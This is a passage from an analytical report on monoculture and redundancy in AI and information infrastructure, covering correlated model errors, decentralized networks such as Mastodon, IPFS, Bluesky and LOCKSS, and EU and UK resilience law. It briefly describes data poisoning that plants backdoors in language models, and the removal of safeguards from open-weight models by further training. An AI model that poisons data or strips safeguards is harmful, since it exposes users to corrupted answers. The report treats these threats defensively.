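Each firm does better with the shared tool whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her. If both had kept their own tools, each would have had a 45.5% chance. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 91% to 85%, because both firms overlook her whenever the shared tool does. Newsrooms that all checked claims with the most accurate AI model could be in a similar position, since a false claim that got past that model would get past all of them.

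In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the dangers of monoculture are exaggerated (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper). They start with the objection that a shared algorithm could shut the same people out everywhere. A simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, gives this worry some support. Even when 20 firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen independently.

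Hedden and Raghavan reply that what matters is who gets a job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. This is a good reply for hiring but not for information. A candidate can take only one job, which leaves the others open, but nothing stops every assistant from giving the same wrong dose. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their reply depends on such limits, and they give film awards as a case without one, since every jury could choose the same actor.

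Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. An honest page that a search engine ranks low at first gets few clicks, so the engine collects little evidence of its quality. Several separate engines would give the page several chances. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple model in which users always choose whatever has the best record so far. With enough users, separate groups that do not share their results are more likely to identify the better of two options. In practice, search companies reduce the problem by deliberately showing some lower-rated results.

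Their main answer is that one algorithm can combine many others. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate of a candidate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An "ensemble", a single algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates, chose better candidates than the firms did when each used its own estimate. Firms that all used the same single estimate, without averaging, did worst.

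This is because averaging cancels independent errors. With ten firms, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, close to that of the nine AI judges, it would fall only to about 0.34. Hedden and Raghavan point out that real algorithms' errors are correlated, though this also weakens the case for using many algorithms separately. They are unsure whether such ensembles are practical, because someone would have to collect and maintain all the separate inputs.

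### What if someone corrupts the ensemble's operator?

Hedden and Raghavan consider people who game the system, but only job applicants. Averaging over many algorithms makes gaming harder, since fooling one of them barely changes the average. In the information supply chain, averaging would help against outsiders who write pages to exploit one model's weaknesses. But the ensemble needs an operator, who can replace its output without corrupting any of the models.

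Suppose readers are split equally among five assistants, and each assistant has a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given month, independently of the others. Alternatively, every reader could get the majority answer of the five. The table assumes that corrupt assistants all give the same false answer:

| Arrangement | Chance that a given reader is misled | Chance that all readers are misled at once |
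|---|---|---|
| Five separate assistants | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ensemble whose operator is corrupt 1% of the time | About 1% | About 1% |
| Ensemble whose operator is corrupt 0.1% of the time | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| Majority vote on each reader's own device | About 0.001% | About 0.001% |

An ensemble of five assistants gives the average reader no extra protection if its operator is as easy to corrupt as a single assistant. When readers are split evenly among five separate assistants and one is corrupt, four-fifths of them still get the right answer, and some may notice the difference and raise the alarm. If everyone uses the ensemble instead, a corrupt operator can mislead all of them at once, and there may be no other answer to compare.

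Hedden and Raghavan's argument therefore holds only in part. If the operator is ten times harder to corrupt than an ordinary assistant, the average reader is ten times safer. Inspectors may also find it easier to watch one company than five, much as Hedden and Raghavan suggest that bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in ninety. But an attacker has more to gain from corrupting that company, and the whole population would be exposed if the attack worked.

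Taking the vote on readers' own devices removes the operator, but each device must then ask five assistants every question. A common cause could still corrupt several assistants at once. If a tenth of corruptions hit all five, for example through a poisoned source, the figure in the last row rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%. The company that supplies the voting software could also become a common cause.

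### Can developers make models fail separately?

Independence would be easier to achieve if a developer could train several models on the same data and still have them fail on different questions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that, for models that sort cases into two groups, this is possible for some errors but not for others.

Some errors come from chance events during training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Training again with fresh randomness can fix these. Cohen and colleagues show that for a suitably stable training method, the chance that all *k* models get a particular case wrong is at most:

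(2*q* + √*r*)ᵏ

Here *q* is the chance that one model gets the case wrong. The stability measure *r* is the chance that its answer changes when the developer trains it on a new sample of data but keeps the randomness the same. If *q* is 5% and *r* is 1%, the limit for five models is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. This limit holds for at least 90% of the training samples the developer might have.

Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose patients with a rare condition make up 0.1% of all medical records, and a developer trains on 1,000 records. The chance that none of these patients is included is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none is included, every model may make the same mistake about them, whether the developer trains two models or fifty. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing them falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for gaps like this, a developer cannot in general avoid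 needing more data.

Starting from the same pretrained model creates a similar problem. Suppose one in ten pretrained models always answers a certain question wrong, and the rest never do. Two products adapted from separately trained models would both be wrong 1% of the time, compared with 10% if they were adapted from the same model.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that when joint failure would be very costly, a developer might do better to split its data and train a separate model on each part, even if each model is less accurate. This works for gaps that arise by chance, but probably not for poisoned text, because each part can still contain enough of it to corrupt a model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tested. If a web crawl contained 500 such documents and a developer split it at random, each half would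 have about 250. A second model would be a better check if its developer trained it on text collected from a different source, or before the attack.

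## Does decentralization remove the weak points?

Supporters of decentralization want many independent operators to replace a few large companies, so that no single breach or outage affects everyone. A system can have a decentralized design, meaning that many organisations could run each part of it, and still be run by only a few. Researchers have measured who runs existing social networks, file storage systems and library archives with decentralized designs.

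### How open systems become concentrated again

Open technical standards allow many operators but cannot guarantee that they appear, as Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023). Anyone may run an email server, for example, but fighting spam has made this much harder, so many organisations pay a specialist instead. Large providers also set their own rules for what counts as spam, and a small provider whose mail they reject has little recourse. Such concentration helps explain why Microsoft's outage in November 2026 disrupted so many people's email.

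Companies can also adopt an open standard without connecting to other services that use it. The chat standard XMPP lets people on different services message each other, but many of the largest services that used it did not allow this.

Blockchains spread a shared record over many computers whose owners do not have to trust one another. But a small group may still write the software and decide how it changes. When Ethereum, a large blockchain, switched to a method that uses less energy, the whole community had to coordinate, which was a form of central control even though most people welcomed the change.

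Some functions need a single authoritative list. If two organisations could each register gov.uk, browsers could not determine which site to load. Nottingham warns that decentralizing one part of a system often just moves control to another part, such as a list of names. The usual safeguard is to share control of the list among different groups of people. Governments, network operators and users all have representatives at ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, but such a body may come under the control of the interests it oversees.

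### Mastodon

Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers. People join one server and can follow users on others. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) tracked 4,328 servers from April 2017 to July 2018. The servers were spread over 351 hosting networks, but three of those networks hosted 62% of users. Amazon hosted 6% of the servers and more than 30% of users.

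The paper's summary reports that almost half of users were on 10% of servers, but its detailed results put 90.6% of users on 5% of servers. The 90.6% figure seems to fit the other data better, since ten servers had about 99,000 users and only 239,000 people in the dataset had posted.

Mastodon's servers were down 10.95% of the time on average. Twitter was down 1.25% of the time in 2007, when it was notorious for crashing and about as old as Mastodon was when measured. However, a Twitter outage could affect every user, whereas on Mastodon's worst day, 6% of all posts were unavailable.

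The servers also shared some causes of failure. More than 85% got their security certificates, which browsers use to confirm a site's identity, from Let's Encrypt, a free service. On 23 July 2018, 105 servers were down because their certificates had expired together. A failure at Sakura, a Japanese hosting company, took down 97 servers at once.

Raman and colleagues tested how far such failures could spread by removing hosting networks from a map of the connections between servers. Removing the five networks that hosted the most servers shrank the largest connected group from 92% of servers to 45%. They also calculated that losing the top three networks would remove 70% of posts, but only 11.4% if followers' servers kept permanent copies.

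These measurements are eight years old, and Mastodon has grown a lot since. They are better evidence of how a volunteer-run network becomes concentrated than of who hosts Mastodon today.

### IPFS

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a file-sharing network in which a file's address is a hash of its contents. If someone changed "weekly" to "daily" in a copy of the methotrexate page, the altered copy would have a different address. A reader who requested the original address and checked the hash would notice if they received the false version.

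Every time the MHRA updated its page, readers would need the new address, normally from a record attached to a readable name. That record would become the new weak point, because whoever controlled it could send readers to a false page. Many browsers also cannot open IPFS addresses directly, so readers go through gateways, which are websites that fetch the files for them. They then have to trust the gateway to check the hash and pass on the right file.

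Researchers have reached very different estimates of how much of IPFS runs in commercial clouds. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) reports that less than 2.3% of its machines did. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) reports 79.6% for the servers that form the network's core. Three cloud companies hosted 51.9% of these servers.

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Suppose a network has 80 cloud machines with fixed internet addresses and 20 home machines that each get a new address every day. On any given day, 80% of the machines are in the cloud. But counting every address seen over 30 days gives 80 cloud addresses and 600 home addresses, so the cloud's share looks like 12%.

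The earlier study counted addresses in this way, while Balduf and colleagues counted machines in each of 101 surveys and averaged the results. Their method better indicates what would fail on a particular day. But even the earlier study's method gives a cloud share of 39.9% on their data. They attribute the rest of the gap to how often each study surveyed the network, though a real move to the cloud may also have contributed.

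The network was hard to break apart in a simulation. After the researchers removed 90% of machines at random, 96% of the rest were still connected. When they removed the best-connected machines first, the network did not break up completely until about 60% were gone. But they removed machines one by one, and a fault shared by the three largest hosts could remove half the machines at once. The machines that stay connected may also lack the file a reader wants. Nearly 95% of the content was available from at least one cloud machine, though some of it was also available elsewhere.

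### Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network whose phone app had 10.4 million monthly users in June 2026, according to The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026). Its designers split the network into parts that outsiders can run, as Balduf, Tyson and colleagues describe in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024).

| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
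|---|---|---|
| Data servers | Store each account's posts | Bluesky, and about 2,000 mostly small independent servers by August 2025 |
| Relays | Collect new posts from the data servers | Bluesky and several independent operators |
| App servers | Assemble posts into what users see | Only Bluesky for the whole network in January 2026, though a group called Blacksky was building another |
| Identity directory | Records where each account's data is | Bluesky, with independent copies |

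Bluesky said in October 2025 that 99.99% of users relied on its infrastructure, so the number of independent servers is a poor guide to how decentralized the network is. For this reason, the website Are We Decentralized Yet?, which measures how concentrated such networks are, treats all of Bluesky's own data servers as one operator.

Bluesky's identity directory is the closest thing to a single point of failure. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counts 66.9 million identities in it, many of which presumably belong to closed or unused accounts. In September 2025, Bluesky announced plans to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association. The transfer would change who controls the directory, but other parts of the network would still depend on it.

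Each Bluesky account's public data carries a digital signature, so an independent relay or mirror cannot change a post without invalidating the signature. But Bluesky's data servers normally hold the signing keys for the accounts they store, so an intruder who took over those servers could sign false posts.

Signatures also do not reveal missing posts. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) identifies the network's control point as the choice of which data servers a relay collects from. A relay that left out a critic's server would still deliver correctly signed posts from the other servers.

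Bluesky users can leave if they distrust the company. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they could move their data to other hosts and continue on a copy of the app. By mid-2025, a few people were using Bluesky without any of the company's infrastructure, according to the newsletter *Bluesky Report*. Cost may be a smaller barrier than it was. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) describes a relay as needing substantial computing power. But in *Introducing Hubble* (2026), fig, a developer who runs several relays, calls them cheap because they can now check updates without storing every account.

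That saving created another weakness, because relays used to keep full copies of the network and still had an account's posts if its data server disappeared. Now the posts may be lost unless the user or someone else kept a copy. In March 2026, Bluesky gave fig $20,000 to build Hubble, a mirror of more than 43 million accounts' public data, and run it for a year. Hubble's design leaves out images and keeps only the current version of each account. It would help after an outage, but if an intruder deleted someone's posts, Hubble would delete its copies too.

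### LOCKSS

LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system for preserving academic journals. Its designers at Stanford University planned for attackers who want to rewrite the record without anyone noticing. Each library keeps its own copy of the journals it subscribes to on a cheap computer, and the computers check their copies against one another. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, describe a version that works as follows:

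1. About every three months, a library's computer calls a poll on one part of its collection, usually a year's issues of a journal. It invites 20 computers at random from a list it keeps.
2. Each voter computes a fresh hash of its own copy, mixed with a random number chosen for that poll. It therefore can't reuse an old answer.
3. The library compares the votes with its own copy. If 20 computers vote and at least 17 agree with it, the library keeps its copy.
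4. If no more than three agree, it takes a replacement from one of the voters that disagreed, then checks the votes again.
5. If between four and 16 agree, it raises an alarm and staff investigate.

Random damage usually affects one library's copy, so that library loses its poll by a large margin and repairs the copy. Someone who alters many copies in the same way produces close votes, which trigger alarms. To change a good copy unnoticed, the attacker has to win the poll by a large margin.

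With 20 voters, that means controlling at least 17 of them. If the attacker controls a share *f* of the library's list, and the invitations are independent, the chance is:

P = Σ C(20, *k*) *f*ᵏ (1 − *f*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 17 to 20

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* computers from 20. A poll also counts with as few as ten voters, in which case seven are enough:

| Attacker's share of the list | Chance of winning unnoticed with 20 voters | With ten voters |
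|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1 in 350,000 | 2% |
| Half | 1 in 776 | 17% |
| 60% | 1 in 63 | 38% |

In LOCKSS, an attacker gains a lot by filling libraries' lists with its own computers and by keeping honest computers too busy to vote. To slow the first attack, LOCKSS requires that before newcomers can join a list, they vote correctly in a poll where their vote does not count. Each library also keeps adding computers from institutions it knows. To deter the second attack, LOCKSS makes anyone who calls a poll do more calculation than they impose on the voters.

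More computing power cannot make an honest library call polls faster. By contrast, Cloudflare's system for distributing bot-detection settings spread a faulty file around the world within minutes.

### Simulated attacks on LOCKSS

Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 computers that held the same journal. They gave the attacker unlimited computing power, unlimited false identities and full knowledge of the system's settings. The attacker took over up to 40% of the computers at the start, behaved well for up to 20 years while filling other libraries' lists, then attacked for up to ten years. The researchers counted damage as irrecoverable if more than half of the copies became bad.

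The system's resistance to attack depended heavily on how many computers from known institutions each library added to its list after a poll. When these made up 10% of the list, an attacker who started with 34% of the computers never caused irrecoverable damage, and one who started with 35% or more did so in at most 12% of runs. Adding fewer known computers made the system much weaker. In the worst case, an attacker who started with 40% had only a 37% chance of being caught in time.

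When the attacker started with control of 34% of the libraries, the attack raised a reader's chance of seeing a bad copy by at most 2.7 percentage points. That increase is on top of the original takeover, which already let the attacker choose what readers at the captured libraries received. LOCKSS limited the spread of the corruption but did not protect those readers.

Disrupting the system was easier. About 60 computers working full time could stop 1,000 honest ones from completing polls, although alarms would reveal this after about nine months. A later paper, *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, proposes limiting how many invitations a computer considers, among other defences. As a result, a library may need several rounds of polls to recover from a major storage failure unless staff step in.

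The results depend on some demanding assumptions. They assume that staff respond to alarms, that most libraries start with a correct copy, and that the libraries run several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw does not expose them all. Separate software matters more when AI systems can find unknown flaws, because an attacker could use a flaw that affected every library to skip the polls altogether.

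LOCKSS also suits text that should never change. A library system built to resist change would be a poor way to deliver an urgent correction from the MHRA, but a good way to show what an MHRA page said last year.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone with enough computing power can save an open-weight model and run it without a provider's permission. Nobody can change the saved file remotely, so a new system prompt at xAI or a bad update at OpenAI would not affect it. Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model in July 2026 when other companies' safeguards blocked their investigation.

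This independence has practical limits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Software can compress it to about 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. Larger models still need several specialised chips, which many organisations would have to rent from a cloud company, much as the operators of IPFS servers do. A saved model also contains no information about events after its training. If it looks up current information in an outside web index, someone who corrupts that index can still mislead its users.

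Keeping a file unchanged also preserves its faults, including any backdoor it had when the user downloaded it. The developer could publish a correction, but each user would have to install it.

Models from different publishers may share faults because developers often adapt the same base model. If 100 products were built on five base models, with 20 on each, a hidden fault in one base model could affect up to 20 products at once. Most developers also download models from Hugging Face, so they share that weak point too. Saving a copy of a model and storing its hash elsewhere protects against later tampering on Hugging Face, but not against a fault already in the base model.

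Open release also helps people who want to do harm. They can train a model further to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot block their accounts or take back the copies. A hosted provider can watch for attacks and cut off the people behind them, although it can also cut off legitimate users. A hospital or archive that needs a fallback may need only a modest model that does a few essential tasks. The need for a fallback is a much weaker argument for releasing the parameters of a model that is exceptionally good at hacking than for releasing those of a modest one.

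### Many small operators or a few large ones

The best argument for small operators is that a breach at one reaches few people. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, Mir (2026) argues in *Outage Chaos* that the internet should be resilient enough that one company's outage cannot disrupt the global economy. Independent operators also make it harder for one owner to suppress a story everywhere.

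Large operators can pay for specialist security staff and spare equipment, and they can fix a flaw on all their machines at once. Nottingham points out that decentralized systems may react more slowly to system-wide problems and may contain more vulnerabilities in total. Mastodon's expired certificates are a small example of what happens when busy volunteers maintain every server.

The choice is partly between frequent small failures and rare large ones. Suppose a million people read health advice from either one large host or 1,000 small ones with 1,000 readers each. Intruders alter the large host's advice with a probability of 1% a year, and each small host's with a probability of 5%. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the small hosts fail independently:

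| | One large host | 1,000 small hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number misled each year | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Number misled in a typical year | 0 | About 50,000 |
| Number misled in a very bad year, about one in 100 | 1,000,000 | About 66,000 |

The small hosts mislead five times as many people on average, but they almost never mislead a large part of the population at once. They lose that advantage if all 1,000 run the same software and an attacker finds a flaw in it.

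Small sites have been protected partly because a skilled intruder had little reason to spend days on one with 1,000 readers. AI may weaken that protection, because agents could attack thousands of such sites with little human effort. AI can also help small operators find flaws and write repairs, but the operators still have to install them. A large operator would probably install repairs sooner, though Microsoft's outage began with a defective repair that the company had installed worldwide.

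The best arrangement therefore depends on the threat:

| Threat | Arrangement that suits it |
|---|---|
| One company's service stops | Several operators on separate infrastructure, with an easy way to switch |
| Attackers find a flaw in widely used software | A large operator that repairs it quickly, or operators with independently written software |
| A host alters someone else's text | Copies in many places, signed with a key the hosts do not hold |
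| An owner hides text or leaves it out | Independent indexes and hosts that readers can compare |
| Someone gradually rewrites old records | Libraries that check one another's copies |
| A provider changes or withdraws a model | A saved open-weight model |
| Many models learn from the same poisoned text | Models trained on separately collected data |

For the methotrexate page, the MHRA would still need sole authority to set the official text, because readers should not have to choose between conflicting doses. It could sign each edition with a key that neither Amazon nor Fastly held, and many organisations could then distribute copies. Readers' software would have to check both the signature and the date, since an old edition with a valid signature could contain advice the MHRA had since corrected.

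## What do laws require, and would stricter redundancy rules help?

Banks in the EU and the UK must plan for the loss of a technology supplier, but the law requires much less of hospitals, newsrooms and web archives. The rules for banks mainly cover service outages, and none of the main regimes requires a second AI provider.

### The EU's rules for financial companies

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the company must have and test an exit plan for moving the work elsewhere without interrupting service to customers. It must also test the systems behind such functions at least once a year. Regulators require some companies to have testers imitate a real attack on their live systems at least every three years.

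DORA allows a company to spread its work over several suppliers but does not require it to. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the company only has to consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and what the alternatives would cost. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes pressure on clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to diversify their cloud vendors.

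A second supplier would not address most of the failures that DORA covers. Outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures, according to the first annual report under the law (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Most of the rest presumably began inside the financial companies.

DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how three EU financial authorities chose them. The authorities collected financial companies' registers of technology contracts, assessed each supplier's importance and how easily its customers could replace it, and gave the suppliers a chance to respond. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list also includes data centre, network and financial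 technology companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

A lead overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. It cannot fine a supplier just for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial companies to stop using the service, but forcing a bank off the Amazon servers it runs on could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports further doubts about how much control regulators will have over American cloud companies.

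### The UK's Critical Third Parties regime

*Critical third parties*, a chapter of the Financial Services and Markets Act, lets the UK Treasury designate a supplier for supervision only if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how heavily essential activities depend on those services and how many financial companies use them. The chapter does not list ease of replacement as a factor, so a supplier with substitutes can also qualify.

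The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury expects the total to stay small.

The Bank of England and two other financial regulators jointly supervise the nine companies. According to Claims Journal (2024), the regulators can ask for a special report on a supplier's operations, and the supplier must co-operate during incidents and document how it manages risks. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, their authority covers only the supplier's systemic services to the financial sector. In both regimes,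 financial companies remain responsible for the risks their suppliers create.

Designation does not guarantee a reliable service. Microsoft was on both lists when its email service failed in November 2026. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, reports that some UK hospitals rescheduled procedures, Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email and New Zealand paused visa processing. But Microsoft's UK designation was only four months old, and the faulty Windows fix dated from the month it took effect. The outage is therefore weak evidence about what supervision can achieve over several years.

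### No specialist AI developer is on either list

As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a company whose main business is AI models. Google and Microsoft sell access to such models, but they are listed as cloud and technology suppliers.

EU officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's designation criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). One of the officials who run the scheme added that AI companies had shown interest in joining it, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also describes designation as a possibility.

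In the UK, a parliamentary committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers that the financial sector cannot do without. The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to add specific AI companies, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

Banks' growing use of AI strengthens the case. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. It also reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde said AI was testing regulators' ability to spot risks that build up across many institutions at once. Lagarde chairs the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. A bank may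 have no contract with the AI developer it depends on, because it can use a model through another company's software.

### When the service works but the answers are wrong

Designating OpenAI or Anthropic would not by itself protect anyone from altered answers. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that two sets of rules have developed separately. Laws such as the EU's AI Act cover whether an AI system is safe, fair and accurate, while resilience rules cover whether a service can continue when something it depends on fails. A bank whose model satisfies the first set can still have no way to operate without that model.

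Resilience rules can also miss a model that keeps running but gets worse. Under the UK rules, a financial company sets an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption it can accept. In Shelby's example, a bank's model for deciding who gets credit becomes less and less accurate when the bank starts serving a new kind of customer. The model still answers every application on time, so the bank would stay within a tolerance measured in hours of downtime.

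Shelby also recommends setting a tolerance for wrong answers. A hospital could regularly ask its assistant 50 questions about medicines and stop using it if it got a single dose wrong, even if it had never gone offline. Shelby acknowledges that this is harder when an outside company runs the model, because the customer cannot see inside it and the provider may change it without notice.

Shelby somewhat overstates the gap in the law. DORA requires companies to protect the integrity and authenticity of data as well as its availability, and to check data they restore after an incident. By Shelby's own account, a UK impact tolerance can measure the extent of a disruption as well as its length. Existing law therefore leaves room for limits on wrong answers, though a company that measures only downtime will not notice when it exceeds one. Shelby's claim that many companies leave AI out of their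 resilience plans is plausible, but it is based on how they divide responsibilities, not on a count of their plans.

The AI Act comes closer to covering deliberate corruption, since it requires "high-risk" systems to have defences against data poisoning where appropriate. But Shelby reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many ordinary assistants will not count as high-risk.

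### Hospitals, newsrooms and archives

NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, is the broadest EU law on resilience outside finance. It covers hospitals, cloud companies, content delivery networks and search engines, among others, and requires measures such as backups, recovery plans and checks on suppliers' security. It does not require a second supplier, and its list of sectors does not include news agencies.

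In October 2026, the UK government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in UK law, including the lack of powers to examine models and to stop dangerous ones. Inspections might uncover a tampered model, but a hospital that relied on it would still need a replacement.

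Some laws require or allow copies of public information. British government departments must select records for permanent preservation, and regulations from 2013 let six libraries copy UK websites. Readers can usually see those copies only on library premises. Neither DORA nor the UK's regime for critical suppliers requires anyone to keep an independent copy of a web index, and the Internet Archive and Common Crawl preserve pages voluntarily.

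| Rules | Who has duties | Main duty | Main gap for public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial companies and 19 suppliers | Tested exit plans, and supervision of the suppliers | Does not cover hospitals, publishers or archives |
| UK Critical Third Parties regime | Nine suppliers | Resilience of their systemic services to finance | Does not cover their services to anyone else |
| NIS2 | Hospitals, cloud companies, search engines and others in the EU | Backups, recovery plans and supplier security | Does not require a second supplier |
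| EU Data Act | Cloud providers | Help for customers who want to leave | Too slow to help during an outage |

A stricter rule would be easiest to justify for public records, because storing a second copy costs little. The South Korean government's G-Drive held 858 terabytes when it burned in 2025. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, a second copy would have cost:

858,000 × $0.02 × 12 ≈ $206,000 a year

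Moving the data and keeping the copy up to date would add to this cost, but a government could afford it. To protect against corruption as well as fire, the rule would also have to require dated copies that the original's administrators cannot change.

### Switching suppliers and breaking up markets

The EU's Data Act is meant to make it easier to leave a cloud provider. Under rules that took effect in September 2025, a provider can require at most two months' notice from a departing customer and normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The Act limits switching fees to the provider's costs and bans them from 12 January 2027.

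These rules strengthen a customer's bargaining position, but they would not have helped anyone during Microsoft's one-day outage. They also help customers who use two clouds at once less, because a provider may still charge what it costs to send data to the other. For a hospital that changes AI models, moving data may be a small part of the work, since staff have to test the new model's answers before relying on it.

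Competition authorities instead try to ensure that customers have other providers they can switch to. In July 2025 the UK's competition regulator concluded that the cloud market was not working well, and found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under its stricter rules for dominant digital companies.

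Mir wants governments to go further and reduce dependence on a few cloud companies through antitrust law and rules that make competing services work together. Mir argues that losing a vital service to a technical error can affect people in the same way as a government-ordered internet shutdown. The comparison is fair for people who cannot reach a hospital or a court, but it concerns outages rather than corrupted information. Competition would reduce the number of people one corrupt company could mislead, but it would not make the corruption easier to see.

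Competition measures can also create rivals that share the dominant company's weaknesses. In September 2025, the US judge in the Google search case ordered the company to give qualified competitors some data from its index and to let them buy its search results. Google has appealed. A competitor that used the data to build its own index would give readers an independent source, but one that only resold Google's results would also omit any page that Google had wrongly hidden.

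### What a second AI provider would cost a hospital

Suppose a law required a hospital to have a second provider for the AI assistant that its staff consult. The staff ask two million questions a year, and the first provider charges two pence for each, or £40,000 a year. The second provider charges the same. Connecting to it, reviewing its security and negotiating the contract cost £60,000, which the hospital spreads over three years. Four times a year, clinicians check 500 of the second provider's answers. Each check takes three minutes, and the clinicians' time costs £60 an hour.

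The hospital could keep the second provider on standby, or it could put questions to both providers and compare the answers. If the two disagree on 1% of questions and a clinician needs two minutes to settle each case, comparing every answer would cost this much in staff time:

2,000,000 × 0.01 × (2 / 60) hours × £60 = £40,000

The hospital could also compare answers only on medicine doses, which make up 5% of questions in this example. All these figures are invented.

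| Extra cost per year | Standby only | Compare medicine doses | Compare everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Quarterly checks | £6,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Second provider's fees | Almost nothing | £2,000 | £40,000 |
| Settling disagreements | Nothing | £2,000 | £40,000 |
| Total | £26,000 | £30,000 | £106,000 |

Comparing doses costs only £4,000 more than standby, because most of the expense is having a second provider. The total for comparing everything is much less certain, and would rise to £266,000 if the models disagreed on 5% of questions.

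The value of a standby provider depends on what staff can do without the assistant. If the first provider has four five-hour outages a year and switching takes an hour each time, a standby prevents 16 hours of downtime. If a tenth of the outages hit both providers, it prevents about 14.4 hours, at a cost of roughly £1,800 per hour. That is poor value if a pharmacist can look up the dose in a reference book, but it may be worthwhile if the hospital uses AI to decide which scans a doctor should see first.

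| Failure | Would standby help? | Would comparing answers help? |
|---|---|---|
| The first provider has an outage | Yes, after the switch | Yes |
| Both providers rent from a cloud that fails | No | No |
| The hospital's own network fails | No | No |
| An intruder alters the first provider's model | Only once someone notices | Yes, if the altered answers differ |
| Both assistants find the same false page | No | Probably not |
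| A foreign government cuts off its companies' AI | Only if the second is from elsewhere | Only if the second is from elsewhere |

A British parliamentary committee has warned that foreign governments could cut off access to AI, citing recent US restrictions, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). A hospital could meet a rule requiring two providers by choosing two American companies, but a US cutoff could still affect both.

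The sums would be similar for a news agency, but more of the benefit would come from comparison. Many publications may reprint an agency's story within minutes, so catching an error before publication saves more trouble than correcting it afterwards. The agency could compare only names, figures and quotations, much as the hospital compares only doses.

### Arguments against a stricter rule

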